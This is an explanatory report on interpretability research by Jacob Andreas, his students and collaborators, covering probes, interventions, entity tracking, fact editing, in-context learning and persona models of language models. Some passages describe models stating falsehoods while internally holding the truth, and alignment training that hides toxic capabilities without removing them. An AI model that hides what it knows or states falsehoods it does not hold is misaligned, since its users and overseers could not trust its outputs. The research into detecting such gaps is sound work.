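# Jacob Andreas's influence on interpretability research through his students and collaborators

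## The people, their roles and the basic methods

Jacob Andreas is a computer scientist who leads the Language and Intelligence group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. Much of what he and his students have published is interpretability research, which studies what information a neural network holds about its input and how the network gets from that information to an output. Most of the networks they study are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what their makers and users intend, are interested in such methods because a system's answers may not reveal everything it has learned.

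According to his March 2025 CV, Andreas completed his doctorate at Berkeley under Dan Klein in 2018, joined MIT in 2019, and also held research posts at Microsoft until 2024. MIT gave him tenure effective July 1, 2026, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions* (2026). He is also the MIT AI lead of the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab.

### Language as a tool for building and explaining

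MIT EECS, Andreas's department, describes much of his work as "translating" between what a network does implicitly and explicit descriptions of it in language or code. In one direction, a person writes a description or an instruction and a machine learns from it. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that houses his group, compares this to learning to bake a cake from a recipe instead of by watching people bake millions of them. In the other direction, a researcher starts with a trained network and tries to write an account of what it computes. CSAIL credits Andreas's students with tools for this second task and reports that the tools exposed unexpected failures in widely used image classifiers.

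In an earlier brochure, MIT CSAIL's *Language & Intelligence at MIT*, the group asked how far the strategies that networks discover match abstractions people already have names for. Where they do not match, any description in ordinary words will leave something out. Andreas has not given up on such descriptions. In an interview with Zewe (2026), *Learning the language of machine learning*, he suggested relying less on external tools and trying instead to "train models to talk about themselves in a way that is accurate".

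In MIT's *Advising statement*, an undated page for prospective students, Andreas wrote that a successful project changes how researchers think long after the particular model or task has gone out of use. He would rather students tried a broad set of problems than built a fully coherent body of work on one topic, and he wanted them to leave with a research agenda of their own. These preferences give little reason to expect his students to share a single doctrine. When he wrote the page, the group had eight doctoral students and three postdoctoral researchers, and about half of its members had arrived without a background in language processing.

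### The doctoral students

In machine learning, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, and the supervisor tends to be listed last. Andreas is listed last on most of the group's papers. He says in MIT's *Advising statement* that he hopes to play an active part in every project, so he probably contributes to the research itself, but the students do most of the experiments.

Evan Hernandez was Andreas's doctoral student from 2019 to 2024 and first author of *Natural language descriptions of deep visual features* (2022). Hernandez then joined OpenEvidence, a medical information company whose team page includes the line "Worked with Jacob Andreas". Contrary Research, an investor's research publication, lists Hernandez as the company's chief scientist and dates the recruitment to 2021, well before the doctorate ended.

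Belinda Li began in 2020 and was first author of *Implicit representations of meaning in neural language models* (2021). The second author, Maxwell Nye, was not an advisee, though Andreas sat on his doctoral committee. Li was still a doctoral candidate when speaking at the University of Chicago in March 2026. The talk's abstract, *World Models, User Models, and Self Models in AI Systems* (UChicago CS, 2026), is the most compact summary of where this strand of the group's work has gone. Li argued that language models build internal models of the world, the user and themselves, and that engineers can use these to build more reliable systems.

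Ekin Akyürek is now a research scientist at OpenAI and works on reinforcement learning (training by reward) for general-purpose agents. Akyürek's best-known interpretability paper is *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2023). According to Akyürek's personal page, the work on in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt) was done during an internship at Google Brain, with Denny Zhou, Tengyu Ma and Dale Schuurmans as mentors. All three are co-authors alongside Andreas, so Google shares the credit with MIT.

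Athul Paul Jacob, also Andreas's student from 2019 to 2024, applied game theory to language models in *The consensus game* (2024). According to Andreas's CV, Jacob then went to the venture capital firm General Catalyst. The firm now lists him as co-founder and chief AI officer of Percepta, one of its companies, which helps established industries adopt AI.

Pratyusha Sharma's advisers were Andreas and Antonio Torralba, an MIT professor of computer vision whose laboratory comes up repeatedly in this history. Sharma finished in 2025, became a senior researcher at Microsoft, and is due to start as an assistant professor at New York University in autumn 2026.

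Kevin Liu, a master's student in 2022–2023, was first author of *Cognitive dissonance* (2023), a paper on language models' internal representations of truthfulness. Ziqian Zhong, an undergraduate, shared first authorship of *The clock and the pizza* (2023), on how small networks do arithmetic, and went on to a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

Among the newer doctoral students, Itamar Pres works most explicitly on safety, and lists making AI systems "safer, more interpretable, and better aligned with human values" as a primary focus. This interest began before MIT, with interpretability research under Neel Nanda in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. Pres then interned at David Krueger's AI safety laboratory in Cambridge. By then Pres had also co-written a study of how one alignment technique reduces toxic output,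 which found that training had bypassed the model's toxic capabilities without removing them. Pres therefore joined Andreas's group already knowing the methods from alignment research, so in this case influence also ran from that field to the group.

### Collaborators who were not advisees

Three people whose names often appear beside Andreas's were never his students or postdocs.

Tamar Rott Shaham took a doctorate at the Technion and in September 2022 joined Torralba's laboratory, not Andreas's, as a postdoc. Her publication list includes two papers with Andreas on automating interpretability, from 2023 and 2024. ML Anthology, an index of conference papers, lists Andreas, Torralba and Rott Shaham together again on a 2025 paper about an agent that examines vision models. The Weizmann Institute in Israel has recruited her to its department of computer science and applied mathematics. Its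 announcement, *Getting into the "mind" of the machine* (2025), gives her arrival date as autumn 2026.

Sarah Schwettmann earned a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, working with Josh Tenenbaum and Torralba, and stayed on as a research scientist. Schwettmann is now co-founder and chief scientist of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for studying AI systems. Schwettmann's MATS profile lists interpretability, monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities as the focus of this work. Andreas's CV includes four papers with Schwettmann, from 2021 to 2024.

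He lists four with David Bau over the same years. Bau also came out of Torralba's laboratory and went on to lead an interpretability group at Northeastern University. (Anthony Bau, who was a master's student of Andreas's and later went to study philosophy at Tufts, is a different person.)

Hernandez, Akyürek and Jacob, the former doctoral students whose papers feature most in this report, took jobs in medicine, reinforcement learning and business. The people who made interpretability their main work and now run their own laboratories or organisations are mostly Andreas's collaborators, who were trained largely by Torralba. Li and Pres may yet change this pattern.

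### Outside contacts and evidence of influence

Andreas has also spoken directly to people who work on alignment and policy. His CV lists a workshop of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in June 2023, a talk at the AI company Anthropic that July, an appearance before the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives that September, and a talk in May 2024 at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. He gives the host and month for each, but no title. The three from 2023 are among nineteen engagements that year, and the other hosts include Sony, an insurance company and a workshop on communication in non-human species. The alignment and policy organisations had a chance to hear about the work, but the CV does not show whether anyone there did anything differently as a result.

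Liu wrote *Cognitive dissonance* with Andreas and two MIT alignment researchers, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. This collaboration was closer contact with alignment researchers than a talk would have been.

This kind of influence is easy to overstate. Interpretability researchers read the same literature and experiment on the same public models, and two groups can reach the same idea independently within months of each other. A later paper from elsewhere may therefore resemble an early MIT paper because of parallel discovery, or because both groups had read the same earlier work.

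The best evidence against those alternatives is explicit credit, where a later author writes that an idea, a definition or an experimental design came from a particular paper. The wording matters, since a name in a list of twenty related works is much weaker evidence than a sentence such as "we follow their procedure". Reuse of a method or dataset is nearly as good and sometimes better, because it shows up in what the later researchers did, such as running the earlier code, testing on the earlier benchmark, or taking over a technique and changing one part of it. Researchers often reuse a method to show where it fails, which is also a form of influence.

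Continued co-authorship shows that a working relationship lasted, but not who contributed what. The papers with Torralba's laboratory are the clearest example of this problem, since ideas could have passed in either direction. A researcher's move to a new employer is the weakest evidence on its own, because the employer may want the researcher's skills and habits for something else entirely, as Akyürek's present work at OpenAI suggests. A move is stronger evidence when the researcher keeps publishing on the same question there.

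### Representations, probes and interventions

Much of this research relies on a few techniques, which a small example can introduce. Suppose a language model receives this text: "The mug is full of tea. Ann drinks the tea. The mug is now". A competent model should continue with "empty". To produce that word, the model converts the text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. A hidden representation, or activation, is the list of numbers that a network computes for a piece of input at one of its layers. In a real language model, the list has thousands of unlabeled entries. In the Anthropic paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call raw activations "opaque to a human reader".

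A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a given property from hidden representations. To find out whether the model's numbers carry information about the mug, the researcher collects many short stories, labels each one "empty" or "full", runs them through the model, and saves the hidden representation at the last word. The model itself stays fixed. Only the probe learns. A common choice multiplies each number in the representation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

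$$P(\text{empty}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

If the probe then answers correctly on stories it was not trained on, the representation contains enough information to recover the state of the mug.

This result is weaker than it may sound. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and in every story both equal $+1$ when the mug is empty and $-1$ when it is full. The probe could use either number equally well. If it puts a weight of 4 on $h_1$ and none on $h_2$, with $b=0$, it returns a probability of about 0.98 when the mug is empty and about 0.02 when it is full, so it is always right. But the next layer of the network might use only $h_2$ to produce its word, writing "empty" when $h_2$ is positive and "full" when it is negative. The probe would then be using a number that has no effect on the model's answer. Perhaps $h_1$ is only a trace of the word "drinks",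 which happened to appear in all the stories that end with an empty mug.

An intervention would expose this, but higher probe accuracy would not. In an intervention, the researcher changes a hidden representation and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If the mug is empty and the researcher sets $h_1$ to $-1$, the probe's output switches to "full", but the model still writes "empty". If the researcher restores $h_1$ and sets $h_2$ to $-1$ instead, the model writes "full", while the probe, which does not use $h_2$, still outputs "empty". This shows that the model uses $h_2$ rather than the $h_1$ value that the probe reads.

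A large, flexible probe can also mislead, because it may learn to compute the answer from traces of the individual words. Its success then reveals more about the probe than about the model. Researchers therefore prefer small probes and use checks such as training the same probe on a network with random weights. But a small probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect.

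Interventions can also mislead. If researchers push a representation far enough from anything the network normally computes, the output will change simply because the network has broken down. In a persuasive experiment, researchers therefore predict a particular new output, here "full" and not just any word other than "empty", and show that an equally large change in a random direction does not produce it.

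## How models represent situations, facts and learned functions

The mug of tea example above simplifies an experiment in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which tested whether two language models keep track of a situation as a text describes changes to it. The paper was partly a response to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained on text alone cannot represent meaning.

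### Beakers and rooms

The Alchemy dataset consists of short passages about seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each passage opens with the contents of every beaker and continues with instructions, written by people, to drain, pour or mix. In a version with three beakers, the first holds one unit of green liquid, the second two units of red, and the third three units of red. The instructions are to pour the last red beaker into the first and then mix. The last red beaker is the third, so it ends up empty and the second keeps its two units. Red and green make brown in this dataset, so the first now holds four units of brown, although the word "brown" does not appear in the passage.

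TextWorld, the other source of passages, generates text adventure games in which a player walks through rooms, opens chests and picks up keys. For these passages, the researchers tried to recover properties, such as whether a door is locked, and relations, such as whether a key is in a chest. Each could be true, false or still unknown to the player.

Li and colleagues used BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million), both very small by current standards. They trained the models a little further on passages of this kind, froze them, and then trained linear probes on their hidden representations. To recover the final state of the first beaker, the probe used only the representations of the words that describe that beaker in the opening sentence. These representations can reflect pouring that comes later because both models have an encoder that processes the whole passage at once.

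The probe averages the representations of those words into one vector $h$. The researchers also ran every candidate description, such as "the first beaker has 4 brown", through the same encoder to get a vector $e$ for it. The probe then picks the candidate with the highest score

$$e\cdot(Wh+u)$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $u$ are the only things that training adjusts. (The TextWorld probe is a close variant that chooses between true, false and unknown.) The table shows how often T5's probe got everything right about a beaker, or about an object or pair of objects in TextWorld, next to several controls.

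| Source of the prediction | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Probe on T5 without the extra training | 74.1% | 94.3% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Rule: nothing has changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Rule: the most common final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

Most of the information evidently came from T5's original training on ordinary text, because leaving out the extra training lowered the probe's accuracy only slightly. Complete descriptions were much harder to recover. The probe got all seven beakers right in only 14.3% of cases and every fact about a TextWorld game right in 53.8%.

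For the intervention, the researchers wrote two passages with the same opening, followed by the first beaker being drained in one and the second in the other. They took the model's representations of the words describing the second beaker from the passage where it was drained, and inserted them into the representation of the other passage, creating a combination that no real text had produced. If these representations encode the beaker's state, the model should continue as though both beakers were empty and should not, for instance, pour from either. The intervention raised the share of continuations consistent with both beakers being empty from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART.

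### The easy cases

Kim and Schuster (2023) re-examined these results in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* and found that most of the Alchemy test was easy. In the three-beaker example, assuming that nothing has changed gives the right answer for the second beaker, and noticing only that an instruction emptied the third beaker gives the right answer for the third. Only the first beaker requires combining its original contents with what happened later.

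In the real data, 62.7% of the beakers had not changed and another 24.9% had lost all their liquid, so only the remaining 12.4% properly tested tracking. The probe was right on 86.8% of the easy cases and 3.1% of the hard ones.

An error analysis in the appendix of the 2021 paper supports the same conclusion. When BART's probe was wrong about a beaker, it always predicted either the original contents (36.8% of errors) or an empty beaker (63.2%). The linear probe had apparently learned little beyond "unchanged" and "empty". In the same appendix, however, Li and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a full BART decoder, which recovered the contents of all seven beakers in 53.5% of cases, against 7.6% for the linear probe and none with a randomly initialised network. So the encoder probably held more information than a linear probe could extract, although a decoder is flexible enough to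 infer some of the contents itself.

Kim and Schuster had similar complaints about the other experiments. Many TextWorld facts hardly vary from game to game, and giving the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5%, which makes 96.9% less impressive. The intervention used only the instruction "drain", so it showed that this word changes how the model represents a beaker mentioned earlier, but not that the representation would encode a more complicated outcome, such as four units of brown. The remaining result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, but it is still causal. A later event changed the representation of earlier words, and that change affected what the model wrote.

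They then built a test without these shortcuts, which they said was inspired by the 2021 paper and Terry Winograd's 1971 thesis. Seven boxes hold everyday objects, and up to twelve operations put objects in, take them out or move them. Any instruction that empties a box names its contents. Among the models they tested without further training, only those in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, trained on code as well as text, could keep track of a box's contents when they had actually changed. T5 could learn to do this when trained on the task.

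Later results were better for small models. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) used naturalistic stories instead of puzzles about boxes. It reports that entity tracking appears in models with under a billion parameters and that large enough models are more accurate than people. The paper calls the 2021 experiments "influential probing work" and repeats Kim and Schuster's objection to them in the same sentence.

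### Shuffled objects

A model that tracks boxes perfectly could do so in several ways. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for the procedure models use, using a task with no words that could give away the answer. The model receives a sequence of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and must output the resulting order after each one. The five-object version is of theoretical interest because many other tracking problems, including evaluating logical formulas, can be converted into it, as David Barrington showed in 1986.

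The obvious procedure is to apply the rearrangements one at a time. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each step would then need its own layer, and 100 steps would need 100 layers. The researchers found no sign of this. Some of their models instead behaved as if they combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then the pairs into fours, then the fours into eights. If $a_t$ is the rearrangement at position $t$, the representation there after layer $l$ holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ rearrangements:

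$$h_{t,l}=a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t$$

Seven layers are enough for 100 steps, since $2^7=128$. The paper calls this the associative algorithm because it relies on $(a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$ giving the same result as working from left to right.

Other models used a parity-associative algorithm, which computes parity first. Any rearrangement is equivalent to a series of swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. A network can work out the parity of a whole sequence in a few layers by counting the odd rearrangements. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity, so knowing the parity rules out half of them. The model then finds the remaining information by repeated grouping.

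Li and colleagues told the two apart with both probes and interventions. The probes worked because parity was readable early on in parity-associative models. For the interventions, the researchers altered the first rearrangement in a sequence, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original representations for longer and longer stretches of the sequence at each layer. In associative models, the stretch they had to restore roughly doubled in length from one layer to the next, as the formula implies. They call these signatures necessary but not sufficient, so a real model may be doing something messier that also produces them.

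Size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned, while architecture and starting point mattered more. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they had first trained on ordinary text and towards the parity-associative algorithm if they had not. Sometimes changing the order of the training examples changed which algorithm a model learned. The researchers could also influence the outcome by training a model on a different task first. Models first trained to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, and models first trained to predict the next item in documents with topics always learned the associative one. The difference matters because models that learned the associative algorithm generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

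In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) describe permutation tasks as an established testbed and show that transformers still fail a version written as computer code, which some other architectures solve. Theorists such as William Merrill and Bingbin Liu had used permutations before the MIT paper, in which Li and colleagues built on their constructions, so that paper should not be credited with the task's popularity.

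### Boxes in larger models

The 2025 paper left open whether models use the same algorithms for situations described in ordinary language. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with Kim and Schuster's boxes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* and found that the models they studied largely do not. They used CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B, open models from 2023 and 2024 that are far behind the current frontier but much larger than BART or T5.

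Their passages end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes on the representations at the last word to recover which box each object was in, and another to recover only whether it was in the box named in that sentence. For objects mentioned in the passage, the first set was right less than 30% of the time on CodeLlama, and the second nearly 90% of the time. The model seems to gather the relevant information when a box is queried, instead of keeping a running record of all the boxes. It also did not work through the changes one by one across its layers.

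This does not directly contradict the 2021 result, because CodeLlama processes text from left to right, so its representation of an early word cannot include later events, whereas the representation in T5's encoder can. But the researchers also looked for updated contents in the words of each instruction, where a left-to-right model could have stored them, and did not find them. They suspect that naming the objects explicitly makes step-by-step tracking unnecessary, which would explain the difference from the permutation models.

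The same study found that when an instruction removes an object, the models mark the object's name as removed without properly linking this to a box. Tang and colleagues predicted that an instruction with no real effect, for example to remove a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, would make the models treat the hat as gone from Box 3. This happened in 84% of cases in CodeLlama and 49% in Llama. Erasing the mark from the hidden representation restored the object in 66% and 59% of these failures, respectively. Studying the models' internals let the researchers predict this mistake, which the original test had missed.

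The boxes paper credits the beaker paper, and this study credits the boxes paper, but other connections are looser. In a well-known experiment published in 2023, Kenneth Li, David Bau and others trained a small model on moves from the board game Othello and recovered the state of the board from its representations. Kim and Schuster discuss it alongside the beaker paper, and Belinda Li cites it in 2025 as evidence for the same general claim. These citations show that the Othello and beaker experiments address a shared question. Bau was also writing papers with Andreas in those years, so an exchange of ideas is likely, but that doesn't establish that the Othello probes came from the beaker ones. Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues were studying chess in a similar way.

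Research on binding, or how a model connects an object to its box when nothing moves, has its own sources. Tang and colleagues trace it to work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt and to papers by Nikhil Prakash, one of them written with Rott Shaham and Bau. They use that paper's division of the relevant model components into four groups. The 2025 MIT paper by Li, Guo and Andreas cites the same paper for the idea that models reuse existing mechanisms when they learn a related task. Both the MIT paper and the later research by Tang and colleagues therefore drew on work by Bau and Rott Shaham.

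### Editing one fact

The 2021 paper ended with the suggestion that researchers might fix a model's errors by editing its representations directly. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, turned this into a method called REMEDI. They give the example of a prompt about Anita's law office, after which the model GPT-J describes Anita as a nurse. REMEDI takes a sentence or phrase stating the right attribute, averages the model's own representations of its words into a vector $h_{\text{attr}}$, and adds a transformed version to the representation of "Anita":

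$$z=h_{\text{entity}}+Wh_{\text{attr}}+b$$

The model then continues with $z$ in place of the original. The same $W$ and $b$ work for many people and attributes. The researchers trained them for their effect on the model's output, with an objective that rewards a continuation fitting the new fact, penalises one fitting the old fact if there is one, and penalises changes to the model's predictions in between. They chose this over training a probe to recognise attributes because a probe may read numbers that the model never uses.

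Given a sentence from someone's biography, GPT-J named their occupation correctly 55% of the time alone and 71% with REMEDI. The researchers also tested false facts, such as that the footballer Megan Rapinoe plays tennis, from a benchmark that Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues had built. Stating the false fact in the prompt made GPT-J rank it above the true one in 80.2% of cases, and REMEDI did so in 98.2%. ROME, the method from Meng's paper, reached 100% by permanently changing the model's weights, but it also altered about 21% of predictions about related subjects. REMEDI altered none, largely because it is designed to change only the model's representation of one mention of a name while the model is running. It does have other side effects, and after an edit changed the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J wrote that he was born in Venice.

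Hernandez and colleagues also used the vectors to predict mistakes by checking whether the representation of a name lay closer to a false attribute than to the true one. This worked only weakly, scoring 0.26 for background facts and 0.24 for facts given in the prompt, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on labelled errors scored 0.93.

### Relations as affine maps

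REMEDI changes what a model associates with a name. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how a model gets from a name to an associated fact, for example from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". Between the two lie many layers of complicated, non-linear computation. The researchers tested whether, for a given relation such as "plays the instrument", one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) could replace all of it:

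$$o\approx\beta W_r s+b_r$$

Here $s$ is the representation of the subject at a middle layer and $o$ is the final representation, from which the model produces its next word. They calculated $W_r$ from eight examples of the relation, without fitting it to the right answers. For each example, they measured how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly, then averaged the results. The constant $\beta$ corrects for this method's tendency to underestimate the size of the changes.

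They tested the map on 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. For 48% of the relations, it gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects, but it failed badly on others. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies in the dataset, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers. The worst cases were mostly relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible answers for one layer to arrange linearly. The paper's most useful warning is probably that a model may need quite different mechanisms for two similar-looking facts, so a single tool may not be enough to read its knowledge.

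The researchers also tested the map causally. To change the model's output for Miles Davis's instrument from "trumpet" to "guitar", they ran the map backwards to find the necessary change in $s$, then applied it. For selected relations, this worked about as well as replacing the whole representation with that of a subject for which the new output was correct, such as a real guitarist.

They also apply the map to hidden representations to see what the model has associated with a name, regardless of what it goes on to write. They call this the attribute lens. They tried to get GPT-J to repeat a falsehood, such as that England's capital is Oslo, by stating it twice and asking the model to complete the statement a third time. The model's first choice was the true answer in only 2% of cases, while the lens ranked it first in 54% and in the top three in 71%. Alignment researchers care about this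 situation, where a model's output conflicts with information it holds. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supported the project with a grant for AI alignment, and the Center for AI Safety provided computing power.

Bau's group deserves at least as much credit for this paper as Andreas's. Hernandez and Arnab Sen Sharma of Northeastern are equal first authors, and Bau is the last author. Most of the factual relations came from the benchmark by Meng and Bau, and the code is on the website of Bau's laboratory. The other authors came from MIT, Harvard and the Technion. Which relations a linear map can capture is still an open question, and *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) cites the paper.

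### Learning from examples in the prompt

Besides facts and situations, a model might also build up a learned function in its representations. During in-context learning, a model picks up a rule from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, suggested that some transformers do this by running a familiar learning algorithm inside their hidden representations.

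They chose linear regression, where each output $y$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input $x$ and the task is to find the weights $w$. Statisticians have several ways of doing this. Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. Ridge regression computes an answer in one go, with a penalty $\lambda$ that keeps the weights small:

$$w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

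The rows of $X$ are the example inputs. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary least squares. The researchers first proved that a transformer of modest size can take a step of gradient descent, or update a ridge solution with one new example. They then trained transformers on a stream of random regression problems of 40 examples each and compared their predictions with those of the textbook methods.

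With noise-free data, a 16-layer transformer's predictions agreed closely with least squares. Even when there were too few examples to determine the weights, they matched the least-squares solution with the smallest weights. When the researchers added noise, the predictions matched ridge regression with the best possible $\lambda$, which is the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights. A single-layer transformer was closest to one step of gradient descent, though not very close. Transformers with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

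Probes on a smaller problem recovered two intermediate quantities that such algorithms compute. The product $X^\top y$ became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, which is the expected order. But both required a non-linear probe, whereas the constructions in the proofs store them linearly, and no intervention tested whether the network uses them. Akyürek and colleagues called this evidence preliminary.

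*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) appeared within weeks of Akyürek's paper and acknowledges parallel work on the same hypothesis, including a construction that matches Akyürek's. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) credits both papers, along with earlier experiments by Shivam Garg and colleagues, with evidence that transformers learn to implement gradient descent. That slightly overstates Akyürek's result, because the paper's deeper and more accurate networks looked more like least squares.

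A larger doubt is whether these results apply to ordinary language models. Akyürek's transformers were trained only on regression problems, and their training directly rewarded in-context learning. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on natural text. Putting examples in the prompt changed the model's output probabilities differently from training it on the same examples by gradient descent, and they concluded that the equivalence of the two is still an open hypothesis. *From Words to Numbers* (2024), a study of how well models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 solve regression problems from examples in a prompt, still called the question a topic of debate.

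## Whose beliefs a model expresses, and whether they cohere

A language model learns from text by many authors, who contradict each other. If some of them write that a vaccine is safe and others that it is dangerous, it is unclear what the model's own belief about the vaccine would be. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that there is no reason to expect a model as a whole to have one, and that it instead estimates what kind of person is writing and continues the text as that person would.

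Andreas makes two claims in "Language Models as Agent Models". The first is that a model predicting the next word sometimes forms a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever would have written the text. This representation is the "agent model" of the title. The second is that it affects what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what they say.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

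Andreas illustrated both claims with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe a set of statements $A$, some believe a different set $B$, and some believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten statements from one author, whom it does not name. The best way to predict the next statement is to weigh the possible authors $a$ by how well each fits the text so far:

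$$p(x_{k+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)=\sum_a p(a\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)\,p(x_{k+1}\mid a)$$

Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are equally large and do not overlap. At the start of an article, the first statement is equally likely to come from either. One statement from $A$ rules out the authors who believe only $B$. It also makes an author who believes only $A$ twice as likely as one who believes everything, who picks from $A$ only half the time. The next statement then comes from $A$ with probability $\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}=\frac{5}{6}$. After five statements from $A$ in a row, this probability is above 98%, whereas a model that ignored authorship would stay at 50%.

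Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A linear probe on its hidden representation at the fifth position identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. If each position holds one statement, no method could do much better, because an author who believes everything will sometimes pick five statements from the same set by chance. When Andreas started the network from the average representation of articles by $A$ authors, it wrote as an $A$ author 89% of the time. Without this intervention, it switched between authors from one article to the next, so the network as a whole expressed no consistent view.

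Andreas took his evidence about models trained on real text from published experiments. In one, from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. The neuron matched reviewers' ratings 92% of the time, and forcing it to an extreme value made the network write praise or complaints. Andreas also used his group's beaker study, treating the state of a beaker as a belief. Kim and Schuster later showed that many of that study's test cases were easy.

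His evidence about goals came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. With a generic prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%, although neither prompt contained facts that would help answer the questions. This fits the agent-model account, but it is weaker evidence than the neuron because nobody looked for a representation of the goal inside the model.

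Andreas acknowledged that the experiments found only narrow pieces of beliefs and goals, all in English, and no general-purpose representation of an author's mind. Models also made mistakes that no coherent author would make. One wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always made it for them as a child. He suggested that models could hold too little text at once to specify a whole person, and did too little computation per word to plan as people do. Both constraints are much looser now than in 2022.

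### Truthful personas

Other researchers soon turned the idea into a hypothesis about truth. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed an explanation of why probes could apparently tell true statements from false ones in models not trained to make the distinction. Although no single author is right about everything, the researchers suggested that authors who tend to be truthful also share other features, such as a formal style, and that a model groups these authors into a truthful persona. The model could then carry truthfulness over from one subject to another.

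They tested this on Alpaca, a small model trained to follow instructions. They used a linear probe on Alpaca's representation of a TruthfulQA question to predict, before Alpaca generated an answer, whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was about 65%, above chance but far from reliable.

They then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that depended on unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after it. Human judges rated 32% truthful before and 58% after. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice at answering questions does not explain the result.

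Part of the gain may be specific to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer, as Joshi and colleagues point out. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers did carry over to this set, lowering the score to 31%.

They built an artificial world of arithmetic to test whether a persona has to exist in the training data. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol applied to 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1, and each equation was labeled with its author's name. Some authors were truthful about nearly every operator in one version, while in the other each was truthful about a different few. Only models trained on the first version correctly expected a truthful author to be truthful about an operator that author had never used. Probes also recovered both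 the true and the false answer from the same representation, which suggests that these small models worked out both and then chose between them according to the author.

Joshi and colleagues refer to the sources of text as agents, "following Andreas (2022)". They describe their work as building on his argument and on experiments with personas, and they thank him for his input. But their starting puzzle came from research on probes for truth by Collin Burns, Kenneth Li and others, and they added the grouping of authors into personas themselves. They also caution that the features that mark a persona as truthful could be superficial.

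### Simulators and the Assistant

Alignment researchers had another source for a similar idea in *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous researcher janus published on the Alignment Forum in September 2022, three months before Andreas's paper appeared. Janus pointed out that GPT-3 will continue a text on behalf of characters with opposite goals, so it does not fit the assumption, made in much of alignment theory, that a powerful AI system would be an agent with a fixed goal. The essay distinguishes the simulator (the trained network) from the simulacra (the characters it produces). Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a system trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of competence up to its own.

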